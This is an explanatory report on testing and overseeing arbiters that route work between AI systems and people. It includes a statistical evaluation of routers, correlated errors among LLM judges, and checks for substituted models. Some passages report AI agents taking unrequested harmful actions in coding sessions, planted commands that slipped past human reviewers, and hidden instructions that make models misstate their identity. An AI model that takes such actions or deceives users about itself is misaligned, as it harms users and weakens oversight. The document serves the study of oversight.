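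Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible if those changes are rare enough for people to review each one properly.

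## Testing an arbiter when only the chosen agent's result is seen

Anthropic's comparison of permission modes is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode. Most arbiters create a similar problem by design, because they give the two agents different cases and nobody learns what the agent that wasn't chosen would have done. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that sends harder requests to a larger model, which makes that model look worse in the logs than it is.

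Suppose an arbiter handles 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. It sends 90% of the easy cases to an AI and 90% of the hard ones to a person. The AI is right on 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, while the person is right on 97.5% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones.

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 684 right of 720 | 78 right of 80 |
| Hard cases | 10 right of 20 | 126 right of 180 |
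| Accuracy in the logs | 93.8% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 cases | 86% | 92% |

The person is more accurate than the AI on both kinds of case but looks 15 points worse in the logs, because most of the person's cases are hard. Overall accuracy with the arbiter is 89.8%. If a manager trusted the logs and gave every case to the AI, accuracy would fall to 86%.

Sometimes the right answer is missing too. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if a judge grants it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as the selective labels problem. The German mammography study had the same problem, since nobody knew how many of the alerts that radiologists rejected were correct. A second agent's opinion doesn't solve it, because there is still no right answer to check that opinion against.

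### Running both agents on a sample

The simplest remedy is to have both agents handle some of the same cases. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes how its software does this for language models by copying some live requests to the router under test, without ever showing users the second answer. A language model then compares the two answers with their sources hidden. Microsoft's (2026) tool for testing its own router presents each pair to the judge in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Neither precaution helps if the judge makes the same mistakes as one of the models, so people should mark some of the answers too.

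Copying works for answers but not for actions, since two drivers can't both steer the same car through the same junction. It is also much easier with an AI than with a person. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, point out that if evaluators can rerun the AI freely, its results on the deferred cases show exactly what deferral gained. In the example, the person got 204 of the 260 deferred cases right and the AI would have got 166, so deferral gained 38 correct answers.

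That leaves the 740 cases the AI kept. The person would have got 716 of them right, compared with the AI's 694, but nobody can know this until the person handles a sample of them. If the agents' errors are unrelated within each group, the sample needs nearly 400 cases for the difference to reach twice its standard error. People may also take less care over cases that don't count, so they should not know which ones those are.

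Paired results can show which groups benefit from deferral. When Palomba and colleagues tested deferral on chest X-rays, it raised accuracy on men's deferred images by up to 26 percentage points. The gains for women were smaller and could have been due to chance, a difference that overall accuracy would not have shown.

Of these remedies, only running both agents shows how often they fail on the same case, and therefore how accurate a perfect arbiter could be. The others recover only each agent's average accuracy.

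### Assigning some cases at random

The arbiter can decide a small share of cases by coin toss instead of duplicating work. Both agents then get the same mix of cases, so their average results on those cases are comparable. Doing this for 100 of the 1,000 cases in the example would add less than one error on average, although the person would handle about 50 of those 100 cases instead of 26.

The main drawback of randomising is that it takes a long time. With 50 cases randomised to each agent, the 6-point gap between them has a standard error of about 6 points. After 10,000 cases, with 500 randomised to each agent, the standard error falls to 2 points. Some errors are also too serious to risk. For example, an arbiter should not give a drowsy driver control of a car just to find out how well they cope. A designer can randomise only the cases where the agents seem about equally good, but then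 learns nothing about the rest.

An arbiter with a fixed threshold and no randomisation still allows one fair comparison, between cases just above and just below the threshold. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that the AI handled one and the person handled the other. If the person is more accurate by enough to justify the cost of their time, the arbiter should defer to them more often. Palomba and colleagues suggest this method, known as regression discontinuity, for situations where the AI's answers to deferred cases are unavailable, as in some outside audits. It worked on artificial data, but on four real datasets most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, partly because the test sets were small. The method also can't be used to compare accuracy on cases far from the threshold.

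Sometimes cases have already been assigned almost at random, so the tester doesn't need to randomize them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the nearly random assignment of court cases to judges who differ in leniency. A hospital could do the same if chance determines which clinician a patient sees, and if the clinicians differ in how readily they pass a case to the AI but not in other ways that affect the result.

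Randomisation matters most when users choose the model themselves. A user who likes short answers may choose a terse model and also rate it highly, and the log doesn't record that preference. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a small randomised experiment, combined with rerunning the models on stored requests, is enough to determine how well each model would do. The ordinary logs can then make the estimate more precise but can't replace the experiment. The proof covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's unrecorded traits influence what the model writes next.

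### Reweighting the logs

If each agent had some chance of getting every case, and the log records that chance, an analyst can correct the averages without collecting new data. The analyst counts each result as 1 divided by the chance that this agent would get the case. The person had a 10% chance of getting an easy case, so each of the 78 correct easy answers counts as 10, for a total of 780. The person had a 90% chance of getting a hard case, so each of the 126 correct hard answers counts as 1/0.9, for a total of 140. The sum is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%, which is the person's true accuracy. The same calculation for the AI gives 684/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 860, or 86%.

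*Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) sets out the assumptions needed to test an arbiter from the chosen agent's results alone. One is that every agent must have some chance of being chosen for every kind of case. A fixed threshold violates this assumption because it makes an agent's probability of being chosen for a given case either 0 or 1, and no weighting of the results can make up for cases that an agent never received.

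The log must also contain everything that influenced both the assignment and the result. If a nurse sends the sickest-looking patients to the doctor but the log contains only test results, the doctor will look worse than they are, even after reweighting. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same problem for judges, who see more in court than the record contains. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for routers.

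Finally, how one case is assigned must not affect the result of another. This condition fails if a person gets tired or hurries because the queue is long.

Even when the assumptions hold, large weights make the estimate noisy. The person in the example gets 80 easy cases on average, but might well get 90 by chance. If 88 of those were right, the reweighted total would be 880 + 140 = 1,020, an accuracy of 102%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases brings this down to about 93%. The estimate gets noisier as the arbiter gets more decisive, because the rare cases that go the other way carry very large weights.

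Many systems never recorded the chance of making each choice. *Beyond IPS* (2026) deals with this in advertising by training its prediction model mainly on the kinds of cases that the candidate rules would select. This helped most where those rules overlapped least with the old ones. The method is useful for old logs, but an arbiter's designer can log the chance with each decision.

### Adding a prediction model

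Another approach is to train a model on the cases an agent handled, predict its result on every case, and average the predictions. This avoids large weights, but the predictions may be poor for the kinds of cases the agent seldom received. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two methods. For each agent,

estimate = average of [prediction + (actual result − prediction) / chance of assignment],

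where the second term counts only for cases that the agent handled.

Suppose the model predicts that the person is right on 90% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. The average prediction is 88%. On the 80 easy cases the person handled, the model predicted 72 right answers and there were 78, so the correction is 6/0.1 = +60. On the 180 hard cases, it predicted 144 and there were 126, so the correction is −18/0.9 = −20. The net correction is +40 in 1,000, or 4 points. Adding this to 88% gives the true figure of 92%.

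The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the assumed chances are right. If both are wrong, the estimate's average error is the product of the two errors. For example, if the predictions are 10 points too high and the true chances are 20% below the assumed ones, the estimate is off by 2 points on average, while the predictions alone would be off by 10.

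The doubly robust estimate is also less noisy. For the person in the example, its standard error is 1.6 points when the predictions are accurate, compared with about 8 for plain reweighting. On nine public datasets, Dudík and colleagues found that both methods were unbiased and the doubly robust one was less noisy, while prediction alone had a much larger bias. They had assigned the cases at random, so they knew the exact chance of each assignment. The method can't correct for a hidden reason behind the assignments, because that would distort both the predictions and the estimated chances.

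### Training a router from logs

Tsiourvas and colleagues used doubly robust estimates to train routers. They took SPROUT, a dataset with answers from 13 language models to 44,241 prompts, and kept only one model's result for each prompt. The table gives the routers' scores when cost does not matter.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignoring how prompts were assigned | 66.9 |
| Predicting each model's result separately | 83.3 |
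| Tsiourvas and colleagues' best method | 85.0 |
| Using every model's result | 86.0 |

A router trained on one result per prompt came within a point of one trained on all 13 results. The simpler correction in the second row alone gave most of the improvement.

However, the simulated logs were unusually favourable. Under the researchers' formula, every model had roughly a 3% to 18% chance of being the one kept, whatever the prompt. A router in actual use might send a certain kind of request to the same model 99% of the time, or always. The results show that training from logs is possible when assignment is fairly random, but not that it is possible with logs from a router that nearly always makes the same choice for similar requests.

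A router can instead create the variation it needs while it runs. *OrcaRouter* (2026) learns only from the chosen model's result, and some versions sometimes choose at random so that they don't neglect a model after a few early failures. The paper also trains the same kind of router on every model's result. Nobody could deploy that version, but it shows how much the missing results reduce performance. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) also hides every score except the chosen model's during training, although its dataset contains them all.

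### When control changes hands during a task

Stored answers are enough to test a single choice between models, but not a switch partway through a task, because the new agent's actions change what follows. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured this effect by branching live coding sessions at a chosen step. One copy continued with a different model, and a control copy continued with the same one.

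When the switch came 30% of the way through, only 3–8% of the later states in the original log still matched what happened. In five cases, either a test based on stored sessions predicted a success or one occurred, and the test was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. The pilot was small and its models solved at most 3% of the tasks, so five cases can't establish an error rate. The mismatch between logged and actual states is much better supported, since it appeared across about 900 runs.

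Reweighting helps little with long tasks because few logged sessions match the new rule's choices at every step. If a session has a 90% chance of matching at each of 50 steps, only about one in 190 matches throughout. Gonuguntla recommends live or branched tests, which are expensive but possible with software. When one of the agents is a driver, a simulator can serve the same purpose.

### Baselines to report

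An arbiter's accuracy means little by itself, so the table compares the example arbiter with what a designer could have done instead. The last row assumes that the agents' errors are unrelated within each group.

| Arrangement | Right, of 1,000 | Cases the person handles |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 860 | 0 |
| Random assignment in the same proportions | 876 | 260 |
| The arbiter | 898 | 260 |
| Simple rule: hard cases to the person, easy ones to the AI | 900 | 200 |
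| Person alone | 920 | 1,000 |
| Perfect arbiter | 969 | 109 or more |

The arbiter gets 22 more cases right than random assignment, so it has learned something. It makes 22 more errors than the person alone but saves the person 740 cases, which is worthwhile if saving the person one case is worth more than about 3% of avoiding one error. But the simple rule gets two more cases right than the arbiter and sends the person 60 fewer, so there is no reason to use this arbiter.

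A simple threshold needs no training, as Moslem and Kelleher note, but it needs a sensible measure of difficulty. In one of LiteLLM's tests, rules based on features such as code and reasoning markers sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model, which was good enough for only half of them, though it could handle 90% of the reasoning prompts. A badly chosen threshold makes any arbiter compared with it look good. Many learned routers have failed to beat even simple lookup.

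### Decay after deployment

Test results apply to the agents and cases at the time of the test, and both will change. Suppose a new version of the AI gets 80% of hard cases right, up from 50%. The arbiter should now stop sending hard cases to the person, who gets 70% right, but the logs show the new version's results only on the 20 hard cases the AI still receives. Running each new version on a stored set of cases would reveal the change immediately.

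Users change too, and if the share of hard cases in the example doubled to 40%, accuracy would fall from 90% to 84% and the person's workload would rise from 260 cases to 420. This would happen even though the agents and the arbiter worked as before. Tracking accuracy separately for easy and hard cases distinguishes such a shift from a real decline in performance. The quality of LiteLLM's router varied considerably between two sets of prompts, so a change in users could matter as much as a change in models. Sun, Chen and Li found in *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) that crafted inputs can also mislead an arbiter.

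Such failures can go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a deployed model for predicting sepsis whose poor performance had not been exposed by routine use. When outsiders tested it, it scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People may get worse at cases they no longer handle. The same review reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI. They found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies performed before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of those performed afterwards. Differences between the patients in the two periods may explain some of the drop.

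Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for inexperienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost vanished after adjustment for differences between the endoscopists. With the same adjustment, the odds ratio for the experienced group, comparing after with before, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The earlier drop corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval, but the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

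On this evidence, loss of skill is a real possibility but far from certain. In both studies, people kept doing every procedure themselves, with AI assistance. An arbiter that takes cases away from people might reduce their skill more, but neither study tested that.

Ordinary logs would be slow to show a decline in the person's skill. Suppose the person in the example gets worse at easy cases, dropping from 97.5% accuracy to 90%. Their accuracy over all cases would fall from 92% to 86%, but their accuracy in the logs would fall only from 78% to 76%, a change that could easily be due to chance in 260 cases. Testing them without help on 100 easy cases with known answers would reveal the decline much sooner, because their errors would rise from two or three to about ten.

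Each kind of change therefore needs its own check, repeated for as long as the arbiter is in use. The easiest warning sign to monitor is a shift in the share of cases each agent receives, which Microsoft's tool reports for its router. Such a shift indicates that something has changed, but not what. Always assigning a small share of cases at random can show which agent has changed, and it gives the person regular practice on cases the arbiter would not otherwise send them.

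## Deciding who oversees the arbiter

Monitoring can show that an arbiter has begun to choose badly, but someone has to act on the results. If two fallible agents need an arbiter, a fallible arbiter seems to need an overseer, who can also be wrong and so seems to need another, and so on. In practice, the layers should stop where the next one would introduce more mistakes than it corrects.

### When another layer helps

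With only two agents to choose from, overriding the arbiter means picking the other one. When exactly one agent is right, an override either corrects a wrong choice or undoes a right one. If all errors are equally serious, these overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

This gets harder as the arbiter improves. Let q be, as in the break-even test, the share of discordant cases in which the arbiter picks the right agent. If the overseer overrides a share f of the arbiter's wrong choices and a share g of its right ones, the overrides help when

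f / g > q / (1 − q).

If q is 80%, the overseer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong choice as a right one. If q is 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely. The table shows three invented examples, each with 1,000 discordant cases.

| Overseer | q before | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices spoiled | q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh view (f = 60%, g = 10%) | 80% | 120 | 80 | 84% |
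| Shares many blind spots with the arbiter (f = 30%, g = 10%) | 80% | 60 | 80 | 78% |
| Fresh view, but a better arbiter | 95% | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |

A second overseer added to the first row would need a ratio above 5.25. The first overseer would have already checked and accepted half of the 160 remaining mistakes, so those would probably be harder to spot.

An overseer who overrides the arbiter at every disagreement replaces it, so the resulting decisions are exactly as good as the overseer's own judgment. Oversight can improve on that judgment only if the overseer, when unsure, lets the arbiter's decision stand.

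The one-half rule also changes when some errors are worse than others. In the London mammography study, the human arbiters were right 96% of the time when they overruled the AI's recalls. Even that may not have been enough to justify overruling the AI, because the other 4% of those women had cancer.

The overseer can instead pass a disputed case to someone with more time or information. A false alarm then wastes only that person's time. But the overseer and the arbiter will disagree only if they make different mistakes.

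### Overseers with the same blind spots

Language models are the cheapest overseers of other language models, and developers already use them widely as judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges are impartial. They started from a measure of how alike two models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

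where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 94%, their similarity is 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67. Goel and colleagues refined this by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each answer.

Nine models judged other models' written answers to hard exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this preference is deserved, because a good judge will resemble other good models. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher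 on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

Hossain and colleagues tested frontier models on the same task an arbiter performs, choosing the better of two responses. Suppose one such model oversees another, both are 92% accurate, and their errors have the 0.56 correlation found in that study. In 1,000 choices, the arbiter would make 80 mistakes. An overseer with unrelated errors would object to about 74 of them, but this one would object to only 32 and miss the other 48. It would also object to 32 correct choices, so letting it override the arbiter automatically would not improve accuracy.

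Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. Many of these items were ambiguous, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. That is unlikely to explain all of the overlap, because Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight judges were worth only 3.5 on a different task.

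A more varied panel of judges can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for just three frontier models from different companies. Different kinds of judge may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and two specialised decision models erred in the same places, so passing cases from one kind to the other gained little.

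It is less certain whether judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, while 9 marked their own answers down. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of favouring models from the same family. Favouritism is therefore worth testing for in each overseer. Shared errors are a more consistent problem, and the best remedy is an overseer with different information, such as how earlier cases turned out.

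### Four places to stop

Economists have studied the same regress among people. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of self-interested guardians in which any two neighbours can strike a deal to avoid a punishment. Unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit, nobody in the chain has a reason to monitor honestly. The assumptions are pessimistic, but the result is a good argument against letting an auditor's fees depend on the company it audits. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) is more optimistic and proposes a contract that makes monitors responsible for their own monitoring. For an arbiter, one could plant cases with known answers and judge overseers by how many they catch.

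A designer can also end the regress with an arbiter simple enough to verify, such as the braking monitor in a Simplex system. A proof covers every case in advance, so nobody has to check each decision. It rules out faults in the logic but not bad sensor data or a badly chosen goal. The approach has a good record in aircraft, but engineers can't prove that a router chooses the better answer to a request, because "better" has no formal definition there. They can still give the router a fixed, published rule, so that anyone with the logs can check whether the operator followed it, even if they can't tell whether the rule is good.

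A person with an override can catch situations that the designers didn't anticipate, but needs enough time and attention, and frequent requests use up both. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people caught far fewer of them than the classifier did. Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment couldn't show how well people overrule needless blocks. People are probably better at deciding whether to switch off a whole arbiter, because they can review weeks of results without hurrying.

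Another option is to tell users which agent acted and let them choose a different one. Their choices can reveal problems that accuracy figures miss, such as a slow answer to someone in a hurry. This doesn't help if users can't judge the result, and it leaves out people who never chose the service, such as someone whose private data a coding agent publishes.

The complaints about ChatGPT's routers showed that users need this information without having to ask for it. Fortune (2025) reported that when the GPT-5 router failed, some users suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Users cannot reliably check a service by asking the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally gave only a family name and a developer. They got details such as their size right less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could usually make them give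 a false name.

Outside auditors judge the arbiter by its results. They can find slow, systematic faults that no single case would reveal, as outsiders did with the hospital's sepsis model, and faults that the operator would prefer not to disclose. But an audit comes after the harm, needs cases with known answers, and will usually miss rare disasters.

These checks work at different speeds. A verified rule can act in milliseconds, a person needs seconds or minutes, and an audit may take months. A car's arbiter therefore has to be sound before the car goes on the road, while a benefits office can correct many of its mistakes later.

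### When the operator profits from the choice

An arbiter can be accurate and still serve the wrong interests. A company that charges a fixed subscription saves money whenever its router picks the cheaper model. In the earlier example, the router sends 40% of requests to a model that costs ten times as much as the cheap one. If the company quietly lowers that share to 30%, its costs fall by a fifth. If accuracy then falls from 86% to 84%, a user would need about 5,000 marked answers from before the change and 5,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

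In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) models this as a game. The company commits to a routing policy that minimises its costs, and the user, who knows the policy, decides after a failure whether to retry or give up. If both models are worth the wait, the user keeps trying until one succeeds. The company then prefers the model with the lower cost per completed task, while the user prefers the one with the shorter total wait. The figures below are invented.

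| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 50% | 90% |
| Average attempts needed | 2 | 1.1 |
| Company's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Company's cost per completed task | 2 cents | 3.3 cents |
| User's wait per attempt | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| User's wait per completed task | 20 seconds | 16.7 seconds |

The company would use the standard model, although the reasoning model would finish the user's task sooner. If the standard model instead cost 2 cents per attempt, it would cost 4 cents per completed task, and both the company and the user would prefer the reasoning model.

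The conflict is worst when the company loses little from a user giving up. Mahmood proves that the company can then save money by deliberately slowing its models until users stop retrying. Suppose an abandoned task costs the company 1 cent in lost future revenue. With the standard model, each task costs 2 cents if users keep trying. If they give up after one failure, each task costs 1 cent for the attempt plus an average of half a cent in lost revenue, or 1.5 cents. Slowing the service no longer saves money once an abandoned task costs more than the cheapest completed one, which is 2 cents here. Mahmood suggests that users could raise the cost of an abandoned task above that level by cancelling subscriptions. Companies could also offer guarantees or let users pick the model.

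This analysis is theoretical, uses no data on real companies, and includes only one provider. With competition, losing users would cost a provider more. But real users don't know the routing policy, so it is harder for them to punish a provider for a bad one.

The incentive also depends on how the company bills. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider paid per token earns more by reporting more tokens than necessary. A router billed per token might favour a model that writes long answers. But an incentive does not establish what a company does, since OpenAI's first ChatGPT router sent more requests to its expensive models.

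Operators have a reasonable case for running their own routers. Sending easy requests to a cheap model can lower prices for everyone, and many people prefer a quick answer to a slightly better one. Operators also know their models and current load better than any outsider. They can also argue that concern for their reputation keeps them in check. VentureBeat reports that when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after the backlash to GPT-5, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed it again.

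But concern for reputation deters a company only from faults that people notice. Few users would notice a two-point drop in accuracy, though they did notice that an old favourite had gone. *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2023) models a monitor under a regulator and finds that the monitor's concern for its reputation is strongest when that reputation is middling. A well-trusted operator may therefore need outside checks as much as an unknown one.

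### Detecting a substituted model

Researchers have developed ways to test whether a service is using the model it claims. The worst results come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell unofficial access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. The study found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three in depth. Of 24 endpoints that each claimed to provide a particular model, 11 failed a test of whether their answers matched that model's style. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

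A failed style test suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. The sellers were also unusual, since 15 of the 17 services belonged to individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves. The study gives buyers of cheap access strong reason to check what they receive, but it is weak evidence about the routers of OpenAI or Microsoft.

Subtle substitution is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish models from compressed versions of themselves, which are cheaper to run. Text classifiers that could tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time did no better than chance here. A statistical test on the answers worked for some larger models, but when only 20% of answers came from the compressed version, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Comparing the probabilities that the models assign to each word worked better, but the auditor needs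 a copy of the original model and a provider willing to reveal those probabilities.

Later methods rely on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick an item, such as a letter, number or colour, from a short list. They repeat each of five such prompts 50 times and compare the pattern of choices with a stored record from the official service. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. But it may also raise an alarm when the provider has only changed a setting, such as a hidden instruction, so an alarm is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation but does not prove fraud.

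Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, used random numbers and strings to detect partial substitution. Their audit caught a service that diverted 30% of requests to another model 85% of the time, and wrongly flagged an honest service 1.7% of the time. These rates applied only to pairs of models whose answers were different enough. If they had already sampled the substitute, they could estimate the diverted share to within 4 percentage points. This is progress, but it isn't directly comparable with Cai and colleagues' result, because a compressed copy is harder to spot than a different model.

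Token counts can also hint that a provider has switched models, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) simulated a switch between two models and found that the difference from the expected count jumped from zero to more than 70. A provider that wanted to hide the switch could presumably alter the counts it reports.

None of these methods can yet audit a router that chooses by difficulty. A request to pick a random letter is easy, so a router working as advertised would send it to the cheap model every time, and the audit would reveal nothing about where hard requests go. The estimates of the diverted share assume that the provider diverts every kind of request at the same rate, but a router's rate varies with difficulty. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the genuine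 model. Even a perfect test would show only which model answered, not whether that model was a good choice.

Trusted hardware offers a firmer guarantee. Some recent chips can run a program in a sealed area and give the user cryptographic proof of which program ran. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way, throughput fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by 15% with only one. In principle, the same hardware could prove which routing rule and threshold the company used. However, the user would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to install the hardware voluntarily.

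### Who answers for a bad choice

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019) bases this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* on several well-known accidents and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation, even though the operator had little control over what the system did.

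An arbiter can make this worse by giving the person the cases most likely to go wrong. In the earlier 1,000-case testing example, the person was the more accurate agent but made 55% of the errors while handling only 26% of the cases, because most of those cases were hard. A manager who looked only at each agent's error count would discipline the more accurate one. Blame is similarly misplaced in a single case when a car returns control two seconds before a crash and the record lists a human as the driver.

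A fair investigation needs to establish who set the rule, what the person could see and how long they had. If the arbiter gave the person too little time or information, those who designed or approved it should bear the main responsibility. A person who had enough of both but failed to use them should not be excused.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and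 to support them.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay should give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

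Article 14 addresses some of Elish's concerns, because an overseer with training, information and a stop button has more real control. But the article doesn't set a minimum success rate for overrides. A company could give an overseer all the required powers but so many cases that they rarely use those powers well. An ordinary chatbot's router would usually fall outside these rules.

### A charter for one arbiter

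Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a week, 800 easy and 200 hard. Its AI and caseworkers are as accurate as the agents in the 1,000-case example. Its arbiter is the rule that did best in that example, which is to send hard applications to caseworkers and easy ones to the AI. About 900 decisions a week are right, compared with 920 if caseworkers decided everything. The office could write its charter as follows.

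| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold between easy and hard? | A panel of caseworkers, managers and applicants' representatives. The AI's supplier and the finance department can give evidence but have no vote. |
| Who sees the logs? | The panel and an outside auditor see every assignment. Each applicant sees who decided their case, and why it went to that agent. |
| Who may override a single assignment? | Any caseworker can take an application from the AI. Nobody can move a hard application to the AI. |
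| What can applicants do? | Ask a caseworker to decide the application again. |
| Who can switch the arbiter off? | The duty manager, immediately and without permission. |
| Who can switch it back on? | Only the panel, after testing it on stored applications. |
| Who answers for errors? | The office, unless a caseworker had enough time and information and ignored them. |

The panel first has to decide how bad a wrong decision is. The arbiter saves caseworkers from handling 800 applications a week and causes 20 extra errors, or one for every 40 applications. If the panel values the harm from a wrong decision at 1,000 euros, the arbiter is worth using only if a caseworker's time on an easy application costs more than 25 euros. The finance department has no vote because its budget would benefit from the savings, while the errors would harm applicants.

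Overrides can only move applications from the AI to a caseworker, because a mistaken override in the other direction would do more harm. Moving an easy application to a caseworker takes time but raises the chance of a right decision from 95% to 97.5%. Moving a hard one to the AI lowers that chance from 70% to 50%. If the AI later improves on hard applications, the panel can change the rule for all of them.

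Switching off the arbiter would raise the caseworkers' normal load from 200 applications a week to 1,000, so the charter should list which applications come first. The office should also check what else depends on the arbiter. When OpenAI withdrew its ChatGPT router from free users in 2025, it also stopped routing distressed users to other models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the default model now did better on safety tests.

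Each week, caseworkers also decide 20 randomly chosen easy applications without seeing the AI's decision. If the agents' errors are unrelated, a 2.5-point gap between their error rates would take about 460 of these applications, or 23 weeks, to reach twice its standard error. The share of applications that the rule classes as hard gives a quicker warning. The panel has to meet if that share falls outside 16–24% in any week, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

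An ombudsman appoints the auditor for a fixed term and a fixed fee, because the auditor should not depend on the office for its job. The ombudsman also adds a few applications with known errors to the auditor's samples each quarter, then publishes how many the auditor found.
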